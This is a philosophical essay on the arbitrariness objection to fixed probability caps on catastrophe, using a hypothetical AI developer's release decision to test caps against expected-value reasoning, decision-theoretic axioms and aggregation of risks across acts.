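# The arbitrariness objection to sharp limits on the probability of catastrophe

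## Caps on catastrophe probability and the objection to them

A probability cap is a fixed upper limit on the probability of catastrophe that an action may carry. Someone who adopts a cap may take any beneficial action whose risk is within the limit but must refuse any action whose risk exceeds it, however large the benefit. Engineers and regulators in hazardous industries have used such limits for decades, and researchers in AI governance have proposed them for decisions about building and releasing powerful AI systems. The arbitrariness objection concerns the sharpness of the limit and what it commits its user to. If the objection succeeds, a cap only appears to be a principled compromise between putting safety before everything else and adding up expected gains and losses.

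In AI, a cap is usually called a risk threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define it as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company will accept, and they saw no sign that AI companies had set any. The companies had instead set capability thresholds, which trigger extra safety measures once a system has a given ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe much the same practice two years later. They contrast it with American aviation, where the probability of a failure that rules out continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A numerical cap on AI catastrophe is therefore still largely a proposal. Koessler and colleagues would also let the cap inform a company's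 decisions without determining them. The objection is strongest against a stricter use, in which the number alone determines the decision, and the discussion below assumes that use.

### One release under three rules

An AI developer has trained a new system and must decide how widely to release it. A wider release does more good. It also raises the chance that somebody misuses the system, or that the developer loses control of it, in a way that kills 10 million people. The developer has adopted a cap of 1 in 10,000 a year on the probability of that catastrophe. Suppose it has five options, that the benefit of each is a number of lives saved through better medicine, and that the developer knows all the figures. (Real estimates of AI risk are nowhere near this firm, but the objection would stand even if they were.)

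| Release | Probability of catastrophe, per year | Lives saved, per year | Expected deaths, per year | Lives saved minus expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted researchers | 1 in 1,000,000 | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| Screened customers | 1 in 20,000 | 3,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| General public | 9 in 100,000 | 6,000 | 900 | 5,100 |
| Free download of the whole system | 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

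Lexical priority is the rule that avoiding catastrophe always comes first, so that no amount of benefit can outweigh any increase in its probability. A developer who follows it releases nothing. The vetted researchers would save 200 lives a year at a risk of one in a million, and that is still a risk. (If keeping the system on the company's own servers also carried some danger, from theft for instance, the rule would pick whichever option had the lowest probability of catastrophe, and benefit would only break ties.)

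The expected value of an action is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Under the expected-value rule, a developer considering a single release goes ahead if the benefit exceeds the probability of the catastrophe times the loss. A developer choosing among several releases picks the one whose benefit exceeds that product by the most. Here that is the free download, which carries ten times the risk the cap allows.

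The cap gives a third answer. It rules out the free download, so the developer chooses the most beneficial of the remaining options, which is release to the general public.

In mathematical form a cap is a chance constraint:

maximise B(x) subject to P(x) ≤ t

Here x is the release the developer chooses, B(x) is the number of lives it saves per year, P(x) is the probability that it leads to the catastrophe within a year, and t is the cap, 0.0001. "Subject to" means that the developer may not choose a release if P(x) is greater than t, however large B(x) is.

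The form of these caps comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) dealt with scheduling heating-oil production under uncertain weather and demand, and *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) turned the approach into a general method. The approach suits heating oil because a refiner cannot promise enough oil for the coldest winter imaginable, but can promise to keep the chance of running short below a stated figure.

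The formula does not include the 10 million deaths. If the catastrophe would kill 20 million instead, the expected surplus of the free download would drop to zero, and the expected-value rule would now favour release to the general public. The chance constraint would give the same answer as before unless someone changed t. The severity of the catastrophe can affect that answer only at an earlier stage, when people decide which events count as catastrophes and how low to set t.

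The other feature is that risk below the cap has no effect on the choice. If release to the general public saved 3,001 lives a year, one more than release to screened customers, the chance constraint would still select it, although it carries nearly twice the risk and 400 more expected deaths. A cap is therefore not always the more cautious rule. A developer can fix this by subtracting expected deaths from the benefit of each release that satisfies the cap, then choosing the release with the highest result. The revised rule keeps the cap at the same level, so the objection applies about equally to both versions.

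### Why a cap looks like a middle path

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2010) sets out the alternatives for people who hold that some wrong or loss outweighs any quantity of lesser goods. Their view covers actions known to bring about the loss, but leaves open what to do when an action only might. There seem to be three answers for an action that would bring about the loss with probability p. One can refuse the action whenever p is above zero, refuse it only when p reaches 1, or choose a threshold t in between and refuse it whenever p exceeds t.

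Zero tolerance, which is how the developer would apply lexical priority, leads to paralysis. Almost any action has some tiny probability, on one's evidence, of being an act of almost any kind. Huemer gives the example of a person who believes that breaking a promise is always wrong. Whatever this person does next has some chance of breaking a promise they made years ago and have forgotten, so under zero tolerance everything they could do is wrong. Similarly, a court that insisted on certainty so as never to punish an innocent defendant could convict nobody. The developer would have to turn down a release that saved a million lives a year if it carried a one-in-a-trillion risk of catastrophe.

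Engineers met the same difficulty when writing software to plan routes for small automated aircraft, described in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014). A strong enough gust of wind could always push the aircraft into a storm or a no-fly zone, so no route has zero risk. The imagined passengers in the paper's example accept some risk but limit it to 0.001%. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) makes the general point that meeting a requirement under every possible circumstance may cost too much or be impossible, and calls the chance constraint a compromise with that demand.

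Maximal tolerance has the opposite fault. It forbids an act only when p is exactly 1, and because hardly anything is certain, this absolute prohibition hardly ever applies. There seems to be little reason to hold it. A developer with this view could go ahead with a release that had an even chance of killing 10 million people, provided the benefit was large enough.

Expected-value reasoning also permits some risks of catastrophe, but without claiming to prohibit them. It accepts an even chance of 10 million deaths for any benefit above 5 million lives. Stefánsson points out in *Catastrophic Risk* that the expected-value formula gives catastrophes no special treatment. A possible catastrophe will not stop the decision-maker if it is improbable enough, or if the other outcomes are good enough. He considers a project that would raise the world's economic output by 0.1% but carry some risk of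 human extinction. There must be some level of risk at which an expected-value maximiser would accept it. That sounds dreadful, though Stefánsson adds that people accept a small risk of death for a small gain when they cross the road to pick up a dropped $10 bill.

The cap seems to avoid both problems. The developer can act, because the cap allows risks below 1 in 10,000. Above that figure, no benefit can justify the risk, whether it saves 20,000 lives a year or 20 million. This will reassure people who are repelled by the thought of a company talking itself into a large gamble because the potential benefit is so big, and it is probably the main reason caps appeal to people outside engineering.

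Caps also appeal to designers because the alternative, weighing a penalty for failure against the benefits, requires someone to decide how large the penalty should be. Ono and colleagues object that even a heavy penalty gives no guarantee about the probability of failure, whereas a passenger who asks for a limit of 0.001% gets it, provided the planner's model of the weather is right. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, argue that balancing a penalty against the main goal in machine learning takes expert knowledge or extra data analysis that the user of an algorithm may not have. They let the user set a maximum probability of bad behaviour instead. In their simulations of insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, an algorithm that penalised low blood sugar often proposed treatments that made it more common, while the algorithm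 with the limit never did so in any trial. One badly chosen penalty does not discredit all penalties, but the result shows why a designer might prefer to set a maximum probability of failure without stating how bad failure would be.

Huemer rejects the threshold because two acts whose risks each fall just under t can together exceed it. He prefers to give up infinite weights. If the certainty of some loss is a reason of finite weight W against an action, then a probability p of that loss is a reason of weight p × W. Risk is then weighed against the action's benefits, which the user of a cap had hoped to avoid.

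### The two parts of the objection

The objection to a sharp cap is that it seems odd for a tiny increase in risk to rule out a release when a much larger increase would not. Suppose the developer is about to release the system to the general public, and its safety team finds that a late software change has raised the annual risk from 9.999 in 100,000 to 10.001 in 100,000. The increase is one in 50 million, or a fifth of an expected death a year. Before the change, this release was the developer's best option. Now the cap forbids it absolutely, so the developer has to release the system to screened customers instead and save 3,000 fewer people a year. By contrast, an increase from one in a million to 9 in 100,000 would add 890 expected deaths a year, but the release would still be permitted.

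The complaint about trade-offs concerns a binding cap, meaning one that would allow more benefit if it were looser. The developer's cap is binding because it rules out the free download, which would save 14,000 more people a year than release to the general public but would raise the probability of catastrophe by 91 in 100,000. By refusing the download, the developer gives up a definite number of lives to avoid a definite amount of risk, just as it would if it had explicitly weighed the lives against the risk and decided that the download was not worth it. Dividing one number by the other gives the rate of exchange. (Where the breadth of the release varies smoothly, the corresponding figure is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, the extra benefit gained per unit by which the cap is relaxed.) If this is right, the developer has still traded lives against catastrophe risk, at a rate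 that it never stated and may never have worked out.

The two complaints threaten different things, so a defender of caps could concede either one and still contest the other. If sharpness is a fault, a cap is hard to defend as a principle, even if nobody objects to the trade-offs it produces. If a binding cap implies a rate at which catastrophe risk is traded against other goods, the cap may just be expected-value reasoning that leaves this rate unstated.

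"Arbitrary" is also ambiguous. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, an essay from Rethink Priorities, a research group that builds decision tools for charitable donors, discusses a related rule, which treats sufficiently small probabilities as zero and maximises expected value over the rest. Both this rule and the chance constraint ignore risks below a threshold. Above the threshold, rounding down weighs risks in the ordinary way, while the chance constraint forbids any option that carries them. Since both rules need a threshold, the essay's distinction between two complaints about it is relevant to both.

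Normative arbitrariness is the complaint that no good principle should change its verdict abruptly at any probability. The essay gives the example of choosing between launchers for missiles that might knock an asteroid off course. Anybody would take a launcher with a 50% chance of success over one with a 49% chance, and 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 200,000. Yet when both chances fall below the threshold, someone who rounds such chances down to zero has no reason to prefer the better launcher. Rethink Priorities compares this to supposing that the laws of nature change in regions smaller than a breadbox. Matter does behave differently at very small scales, but physicists can explain why, and nobody picked the scale at which this happens. The defender of a cap similarly needs to explain what changes at 1 in 10,000.

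Threshold arbitrariness is the complaint that nothing justifies setting the cap at one number, such as 1 in 10,000, rather than a nearby one, such as 1 in 9,000 or 1 in 12,000. A developer could at least try to infer the number from judgements about particular cases. The philosopher Bradley Monton does this with a gambling game in which the prize starts at $2 and doubles every time a coin lands tails, until the first heads ends the game. Each possible flip adds $1 to the expected winnings, without limit, but Monton would pay only $50 to play. The game is worth $50 to someone who disregards everything after the fiftieth flip, so the probability below which he ignores outcomes must lie between 1 in 1.1 quadrillion and 1 in 2.3 quadrillion. A developer could likewise consider which releases it would and would not be willing to make, and infer a value of t from the answers. It would then have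 a reason for its number, but it would still need to explain why a fifth of an expected death should matter so much more at that number than anywhere else.

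## Why a tiny step over the line decides everything

Suppose the developer can make one of two releases, or none. A narrow release would save 1,000 lives a year at a risk of 0.99t, where t is the cap of 1 in 10,000. A broad release would save a million lives a year at a risk of 1.01t. If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the narrow release carries 990 expected deaths a year and the broad one 1,010. A developer who follows the cap has to choose the narrow release, saving 999,000 fewer lives a year to avoid 20 expected deaths a year.

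The cap would forbid the broad release even if that release saved 20 million lives a year, twice as many as the catastrophe would kill. Causing a death may well be worse than failing to prevent one, but that is equally true at a probability of 0.99t, where the cap lets the developer put 10 million people at risk to save 1,000.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) call a theory timid if it recommends giving up gains of any size to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A cap is timid only at the line. Below the line, as noted earlier, the developer may accept hundreds more expected deaths for a single extra life saved.

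### A penny for a design that never fails

This indifference to risk below the line is a separate fault. Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, compare two designs for a product. The cheaper design meets all its safety constraints with exactly the probability the cap requires. The other costs a penny more and never fails. An engineer who minimises cost under a chance constraint will always end up with the cheaper design, possibly without noticing that the other existed. This could cause legal trouble, because under modern product-liability law an injured customer can sue over a defective design if a negligibly more expensive one would have prevented the injury.

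A company that can leave out a safety measure and still satisfy the cap will do so whether that saves a few dollars or, in Bordley and Pollock's example, a hundred billion. Bordley and Pollock propose that engineers choose the design most likely to both work safely and meet an uncertain cost target. If the target follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $10,000, and the cheaper design fails 1 time in 10,000, this rule favors the safe design as long as it costs no more than about a dollar extra.

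Subtracting expected deaths from benefits, as in the revised rule described earlier, would solve the penny problem but leave the broad release forbidden.

### Tossing a coin to get under the cap

Suppose a release would save 30,000 lives a year at a risk of 1.5t. The cap forbids it, so the developer releases nothing. But the developer could instead toss a coin and make the release only if it lands heads. This plan carries a risk of 0.75t and saves 15,000 lives a year on average. The cap allows this plan, which does more good than releasing nothing, so the developer should adopt it.

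This violates independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportion does not change which of the two is preferred. Call the release R and releasing nothing N.

1. The developer ranks N above R, because R exceeds the cap.
2. By independence, it should then rank a coin toss between N and N above a coin toss between R and N.
3. A coin toss between N and N is simply N.
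4. So it should rank N above the coin toss between R and N. In fact it ranks the coin toss higher.

If the coin lands tails, the developer does what it would have done anyway. If the coin lands heads, the developer makes a release that its own rule forbids. There is no way for the coin to land that makes tossing it look like a good idea by the developer's own standards. And the trick works for any release at all, provided the chance of making it is small enough. The cap would even allow a draw with one losing ticket in 10,000, where the losing ticket commits the developer to a release that is certain to kill 10 million people. (Randomising does have a respectable use in optimisation, which comes up later.)

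Independence has serious critics, so perhaps a defender of caps can reject it. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2005) gives an example in the style of the economist Maurice Allais. Someone who values safety might consider $1,000 for certain just as good as a 90% chance of $3,000. But if a coin toss first decides whether there will be any prize, neither option is safe, and the same person might reasonably prefer the chance at $3,000. This reasoning doesn't justify the developer's choices, because releasing nothing is perfectly safe with or without a coin toss. The developer won't give up that safety for the release, but will give it up for a coin toss that may lead to the release.

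Safety engineers use caps, which they call risk acceptance criteria. Abrahamsen and Aven (2008), in *On the consistency of risk acceptance criteria with normative theories for decision-making*, show that using these criteria may violate independence. The criteria may also violate rank-dependent utility theory, which lets people give extra weight to the worst outcomes and requires independence only between gambles whose outcomes rise and fall together, although the conflict with expected utility theory is greater. So a defender cannot simply say that caps express a stronger aversion to bad outcomes than expected utility theory allows, at least if rank-dependent utility theory is the model of that aversion.

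The violation can also cost the developer money. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes a scheme for exploiting people who round small probabilities down to zero, and it also works against caps. Suppose the developer has arranged the coin toss but can still cancel after seeing heads. It knows that it would cancel, because the risk would then be 1.5t, so the arrangement is worth no more to it than releasing nothing. A contractor now offers, for a fee, to run the toss and the release automatically, with no option to cancel. The developer accepts, and so pays for a gamble that it could have had for free by sticking to its plan. It could resolve to stick to the plan, but after heads it would then have to make a release that its own cap forbids. Kosonen thinks a similar resolution is untenable when keeping it means taking a serious risk of something very bad.

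A more practical problem arises if we replace the coin with an unknown fact. Suppose a release would save 6,000 lives a year, and there is an even chance that the system contains a hidden flaw. The risk is 1.5t with the flaw and zero without it, so the overall risk is 0.75t and the developer may release the system. Suppose also that a free test would reveal whether the flaw is there. If the developer runs the test, it has an even chance of having to withhold the system, so the expected benefit falls from 6,000 lives to 3,000. A developer who maximises benefit under the cap should therefore refuse a free safety test. If the developer maximised expected value instead, the test would not change its decision, since even the flawed system saves 6,000 lives against 1,500 expected deaths.

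Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave the original example of information with negative value under a chance constraint. Jagannathan later proposed a utility function under which the information did not have negative value, but LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, objected that this was a different problem and so did not refute Blau's example. The difficulty extends beyond caps. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that anyone who violates independence will want to avoid information in some situation.

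### No point of indifference

Continuity is the axiom that, given a best, a middle and a worst outcome, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the best outcome is saving a million lives, the middle one is saving 6,000, and the worst is the catastrophe. The developer can either save the 6,000 for certain or take a gamble that results in the catastrophe with probability p and otherwise saves the million.

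Under expected value, the gamble is better when p is small and worse when p is large. The two options are equally good where

1,000,000(1 − p) − 10,000,000p = 6,000

which gives a p of about 9%. Under the cap, the gamble is better at every p up to 1 in 10,000 and forbidden at every p above. No value of p makes the options equally good. At exactly 1 in 10,000 the gamble is still ahead by about 993,000 lives, even after subtracting the expected deaths, and the smallest further step rules it out.

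This failure is milder than that of lexical priority, under which no gamble with any chance of catastrophe could beat the certain 6,000 lives. Under the cap, some such gambles are better than the certain outcome and others are worse. This satisfies a weaker version of the axiom, which requires only one of each.

But a cap fails even the weaker version if the best option is a release with a risk of exactly t. Adding any further chance of catastrophe, even one in a trillion, raises the risk above t, and the developer would then pay a substantial sum to remove that added chance. Kosonen finds the same pattern in people who ignore small probabilities, who end up caring a great deal about very small changes in them, but considers this less worrying than paying for nothing, since the payment does buy a slightly lower risk. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, likewise finds the case from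 exploitation compelling for independence but more limited for continuity.

Some writers have long treated continuity as the one axiom that a sensible person might give up. Bordley and Pollock cite a survey of the debate by Fishburn and LaValle that reaches this conclusion. But the person they have in mind considers any chance of failure infinitely worse than none, and should choose only among designs that cannot fail. This defence of discontinuity therefore supports a jump at zero, which is lexical priority, but not a jump at 1 in 10,000.

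### One death at a time

A defender might still insist that catastrophes are special, and that no small gain could exactly balance the risk of one. Stefánsson calls this the anti-continuity judgement. For example, many people would say that if the world were in a fantastic state, a rational planner would not accept any risk of human extinction so that one person could enjoy an extra minute of happy life.

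The philosopher Larry Temkin tried to show that this judgement conflicts with others that seem just as obvious. He imagined a series of incomes, starting above $1 million a year and falling by a dollar at a time to zero. It seems fine to risk losing one dollar for a good enough chance of gaining one, but not for a rich person to risk everything for an extra dollar. Temkin argued that anyone who accepts the small gambles must accept the large one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found that his proof assumed expected utility theory, which already includes continuity, and they replaced the proof with a better one.

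Their proof uses five outcomes, a to e, each worse than the one before. By continuity between neighbours, b is as good as some gamble between a and c, c is as good as some gamble between b and d, and d is as good as some gamble between c and e. Substituting the equivalent gamble for d, and then for c, gives a compound gamble that is exactly as good as b and can end in e. If each gamble were 50-50, the chance of e would be one in eight.

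The step that replaces an outcome with an equally good gamble relies on a principle closely related to independence. Defenders of caps have already rejected independence, so the argument need not persuade them. Stefánsson (2021), in *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, reaches much the same result without that principle.

We can apply the argument to the developer if we rank outcomes by how many people die in a year, whether from the system or from diseases it could have cured. The best outcome is no deaths, the next is one death, and so on down to the catastrophe, which is 10 million deaths. The argument has three premises.

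- Continuity in easy cases: for any three neighbouring outcomes, some gamble between the outer two is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Downward trade-off: if the worse outcome of a gamble becomes one step worse, some increase in the chance of the better outcome exactly makes up for it.
- Transitivity of indifference: if A is as good as B, and B is as good as C, then A is as good as C.

The published paper states the trade-off only for three neighbouring outcomes, but the argument needs the more general form in Stefánsson's preprint. The figures below assume that every death counts equally, though the argument requires only that some suitable figure exists at each step.

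1. One death for certain is as good as an even chance of no deaths or two.
2. Replace the two deaths with three. The chance of no deaths must rise to two in three.
3. Replace the three deaths with four. The chance of no deaths must rise to three in four.
4. Continue in the same way down to 10 million deaths. The chance of no deaths is now 9,999,999 in 10 million.
5. By transitivity, one death for certain is exactly as good as this last gamble, which carries a 1 in 10 million risk of the catastrophe.

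So a small gain can balance a risk of catastrophe. A defender of caps may not mind this result, because 1 in 10 million is far below the cap. But Stefánsson adds a mirror-image premise, that a higher chance of the worse outcome can balance an improvement in the better one, and from this derives full continuity, which contradicts the cap. Suppose 5,000 people will die of disease this year unless the developer releases its system. If deaths count equally, a release that saves them all is as good as no release when its risk is 5t. For a developer with a cap, no level of risk makes the two options equally good. It would much rather release the system at a risk of t, but the cap forbids the release at a risk just above t.

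The defender should be reluctant to reject transitivity, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz would abandon only as a "desperate measure". The obvious premise to reject is downward trade-off, at the step where the worse outcome becomes a catastrophe. Take an even chance of no deaths or 9,999,999 deaths. If the worse outcome becomes 10 million deaths, the premise implies that a slightly smaller chance of it would be equally bad. Under the cap, no chance of it would be equally bad, because a chance above 1 in 10,000 is forbidden and a chance below that is plainly better than an even chance of 9,999,999 deaths. Continuity in easy cases fails at the same step. The defender now has to explain two sharp lines, one in probability and one in severity, between 9,999,999 and 10 million deaths.

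Stefánsson shows that someone can consistently keep the anti-continuity judgement by restricting both premises to outcomes short of catastrophe. He also suggests a principle for such a person, that a risk of catastrophe can be exactly balanced if the possible gain is large enough, but not otherwise. A cap does the reverse. Under the revised cap, which subtracts expected deaths, some risk below t exactly balances a small gain, but no risk balances a large one, because the risk needed would be above t, where the cap forbids everything. Stefánsson finds it too extreme to say that no improvement, however large, could justify any risk of catastrophe. Defenders of caps say this about every risk above t, though not about smaller risks.

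Arrhenius and Rabinowicz would reject continuity in easy cases, and their reason gives some support to the defender of sharp limits. As lives get gradually worse, they change at some point from satisfactory to unsatisfactory. Someone with a satisfactory life might reasonably refuse to take any risk of an unsatisfactory one in exchange for a small improvement, even though the two lives differ very little. A line between disasters and lesser misfortunes could matter in the same way. It is harder to see what category changes at a probability of 1 in 10,000. Beckstead and Thomas point out that probability has no natural threshold between high and low. The only obvious boundary is between zero and everything else.

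### When the estimates are rough

So far the developer has known the risks exactly. Suppose instead that its estimates have lognormal errors, meaning that the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the true risk, with a standard deviation of ln 3. About two-thirds of estimates then fall between a third of the true risk and three times it. For a release with true risk r, the estimate falls below the cap t with probability Φ(ln(t/r)/ln 3), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

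| True risk | Chance that the estimate falls under the cap |
|---|---|
| 0.1t | 98% |
| 0.33t | 84% |
| 0.9t | 54% |
| 1.1t | 47% |
| 3t | 16% |
| 10t | 2% |

The cap separates very safe releases from very dangerous ones quite well, but near the line it does little better than chance. If two teams independently assessed a release with a true risk of 0.9t, they would reach opposite verdicts about half the time. The narrow release, at 0.99t, has a 50.4% chance of passing, and the broad release, at 1.01t, has a 49.6% chance.

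The table shows that the chance of passing declines smoothly as the true risk rises, which gives a defender some support. But the developer has only an estimate of that risk, and the verdict still jumps when the estimate crosses t. If a revision moves the estimate for the broad release from 0.99t to 1.01t, the developer has learned almost nothing about the danger but must give up a million lives a year.

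If the developer is unsure of the true risk, then for a single decision it should compare the cap with the average of the risks it thinks possible, and the high ones pull that average up. With a lognormal spread of the same width, the average is about 1.8 times the central estimate, so a release with a central estimate of 0.6t is already over the cap. Engineers allow for this with safety margins. A margin moves the line to a lower estimate, but the verdict still changes abruptly there.

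### Vague lines and lines that must fall somewhere

The objection may demand too much. If a negligible increase in risk could never change the verdict, the developer could start with a harmless release, add risk in one-in-a-billion steps, and eventually be allowed a release that was certain to cause the catastrophe. This is the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing grains one at a time eventually leaves a single grain, which is not a heap. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think that continuity in easy cases seems plausible for the same reason. The line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory is vague, so no particular application of the principle is clearly false. A defender of the cap could likewise say that it is vague and that no particular step clearly crosses it.

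The comparison with heaps does show that a rule isn't flawed just because its verdict changes at some small step. Expected-value reasoning has such steps too. The free download from the earlier example would save 20,000 lives a year, so under expected value it stops being worthwhile when its risk passes 2 in 1,000. A step of one in 50 million can change the verdict there, but the download and no release are equally good at that point, so the wrong choice adds at most a fifth of an expected death. At the cap, a step of the same size meant that the developer saved 3,000 fewer lives a year. The objection should therefore be that too much changes at the line, and appealing to vagueness doesn't answer that.

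On one standard account of vagueness, a vague claim is true if it is true on every way of making its terms precise. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that on this account continuity definitely fails somewhere, even though no particular place is definitely where it fails. The same holds for a vague cap, since every way of making it precise puts a jump somewhere. The developer could remove the jump by replacing the cap with a band, and demanding more benefit for each extra bit of risk as a release moves up through it. But it would then be weighing benefit against risk, which it adopted the cap to avoid.

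Any line must fall somewhere, which is a fair reply to a complaint about the exact number. There are also practical reasons, discussed later, for choosing a number and sticking to it. But reasonable ways of choosing can lead to quite different numbers. Kosonen recounts two early attempts to say which probabilities are small enough to ignore. Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, the probability that a man of 56 would die within a day, a risk that sensible people do not worry about. Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men of 47 and 37.

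Beckstead and Thomas give a better argument that a line has to fall somewhere. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of exchanges, each of which multiplies the ticket's years by ten and the probability of its working by 0.999. Each exchange looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10^21 of working. Anyone who keeps to transitivity must either accept such a gamble or, at some stage, turn down gains of any size to avoid a tiny loss of probability. The same goes for chances of bad outcomes, so caps are not alone in being timid in this way.

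Still, the refusal need not be abrupt. The most natural explanation Beckstead and Thomas find for timidity is an upper limit on value. Each further year then adds less, and the exchanges gradually stop being worthwhile. They see problems with this view too, but it explains why the person stops. By contrast, the developer with a cap on the probability of catastrophe turns down the broad release even though a million more lives are worth as much as ever.

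### Rounding down what nobody can measure

In its essay, Rethink Priorities defends thresholds by pointing to the limits of evidence. A ruler marked only in centimetres can show that a board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Evidence about probabilities also has a limited resolution. A weather forecaster may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. Very small probabilities often lie below what the evidence can resolve, and Rethink Priorities argues that people may then treat them as zero.

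This is an attractive answer to both complaints of arbitrariness. The quality of the evidence roughly sets the threshold, so there is a reason for the number. The principles of rational choice are the same on both sides of the threshold, but below it people lack the information to apply them. Some arbitrariness remains, because somebody must decide how much uncertainty is enough to permit rounding down. For example, the essay leaves open whether someone who is 75% confident that a probability is above the level that matters may still round it down.

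This argument might excuse a developer who ignores risks below 1 in 10,000 because its safety team cannot tell them apart, but it gives no reason to forbid every risk above that figure. Where the evidence is good enough to measure a risk, the developer can weigh that risk against the benefit. Near the line, the argument even counts against the cap. If the evidence cannot distinguish 0.99t from 1.01t, the developer should treat the two releases as equally risky, but the cap permits one and forbids the other.

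Catastrophes are also the hardest case for rounding down, as Rethink Priorities accepts. When there is one unlikely disaster to consider, and underestimating its probability would be much worse than overestimating it, treating the probability as zero looks reckless. The essay's best answer is that people in this position have good reason to act on a figure from the higher end of the range their evidence allows. The developer is in this position. The evidential argument would also have an odd effect on the developer's cap. The developer would have to lower the cap if its safety team learned to measure smaller risks, and could raise it if the team got worse at measuring them.

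## Counting risk by act, by series or by year

So far the developer has made one decision at a time. Suppose it now makes 100 releases in a single year, each with a risk of 0.9t, where t is still 1 in 10,000. The cap allows every one of them. If the risks are independent, the probability that at least one release leads to the catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.00009)^100 ≈ 0.009

The year's hundred releases carry a combined risk of catastrophe of about 0.9%, some 90 times the cap of 1 in 10,000. If the cap applies to each release, the developer has complied every time, but if it applies to the year's releases taken together, the developer should have stopped after the first. Somebody has to decide which of these the cap covers before it can be used to judge the developer.

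Expected-value reasoning doesn't require this decision. If each release saves 6,000 lives and carries 900 expected deaths, and these figures add across releases, then a hundred releases save 600,000 lives and carry 90,000 expected deaths. The developer should go ahead whether it considers the releases one at a time or all together.

A cap on the total also requires the developer to know how the systems' risks are connected, which it could not learn from a hundred separate estimates. The combined risk of all 100 systems is only 0.9t if they share a hidden flaw that would cause the catastrophe through all of them or none, but nearly 90t if their risks are independent.

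### Two permitted acts that make a forbidden one

Huemer objects to risk thresholds for this reason, and two acts are enough for his argument. It relies on a principle he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. If someone may do A whether or not they do B, and may do B whether or not they do A, then they may do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases like that of a bomb technician who can defuse a bomb by cutting the red wire or the blue wire, but will set it off by cutting both. She may cut the red wire only if she leaves the blue one alone.

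Now take two very beneficial releases, A and B, with independent risks of 0.9t each.

1. The risk of A is below t whether or not the developer makes B, so the cap allows A either way.
2. The cap allows B either way, for the same reason.
3. By the principle, the developer may therefore make both.
4. But making both carries a risk of about 1.8t, which the cap forbids.

Huemer finds versions of this argument in a 1983 paper by Eric Von Magnus and in Smith and Jackson's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Smith and Jackson imagine two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. The only way to save either group is to shoot the skier responsible. The shooter believes it is permissible to kill a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, and cannot tell whether the skiers are innocent. If each skier's probability of being innocent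 is just below the threshold, the shooter may kill either one but not both.

A defender of the threshold might say that it applies only to single acts, so a permissible shot stays permissible however many follow. But a good enough marksman could hit both skiers with one bullet. This view would allow shooting them with two bullets but not with one. Similarly, the developer could release two systems on different days but not in the same package, even though the danger to the public would be the same.

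Huemer also describes the reverse problem, which affects rules that prioritize a great good once its probability is high enough. A donor has $20,000, and two struggling artists each need $10,000 to keep working. Each has slightly less than the threshold chance of producing a masterpiece. Each gift is a mistake when judged alone, because the money would do more good among the poor. But the donor ought to make both gifts if they are judged together, because the combined chance of a masterpiece passes the threshold.

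### Capping the whole series

The natural reply is that a cap applies to sequences of acts as well as single acts. Huemer attributes roughly this view to Patrick Hawley, who answered Smith and Jackson in *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008). On this view, the developer may make release A only if it does not also make B, so the first step of the argument is false. This seems sensible for two releases.

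Huemer uses criminal trials as a test case. Suppose it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, and the greatest acceptable risk of punishing one is t. A country's courts convict only when the probability that the defendant is innocent is below 0.001t, so each conviction is well within the limit. But a thousand convictions near the courts' threshold bring the total risk to about t. If t is 1 in 10,000, a million such convictions carry a nearly 10% risk that at least one is mistaken. A cap on the whole series would therefore forbid almost any system of criminal justice in a large society.

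This example is a weaker objection to a cap on AI catastrophe. A country cannot do without courts, but it could manage with fewer AI releases, and people may reasonably hope never to see a disaster that kills 10 million. But the developer's series of releases has no obvious end. If the cap covers everything it will ever release, any steady level of risk will eventually add up to more than the cap. The developer could allow itself t/2 in the first year, t/4 in the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds t, but by the eleventh year its allowance would be less than a two-thousandth of t. Restarting the count every January avoids this shrinking allowance, but the risk then accumulates from year to year.

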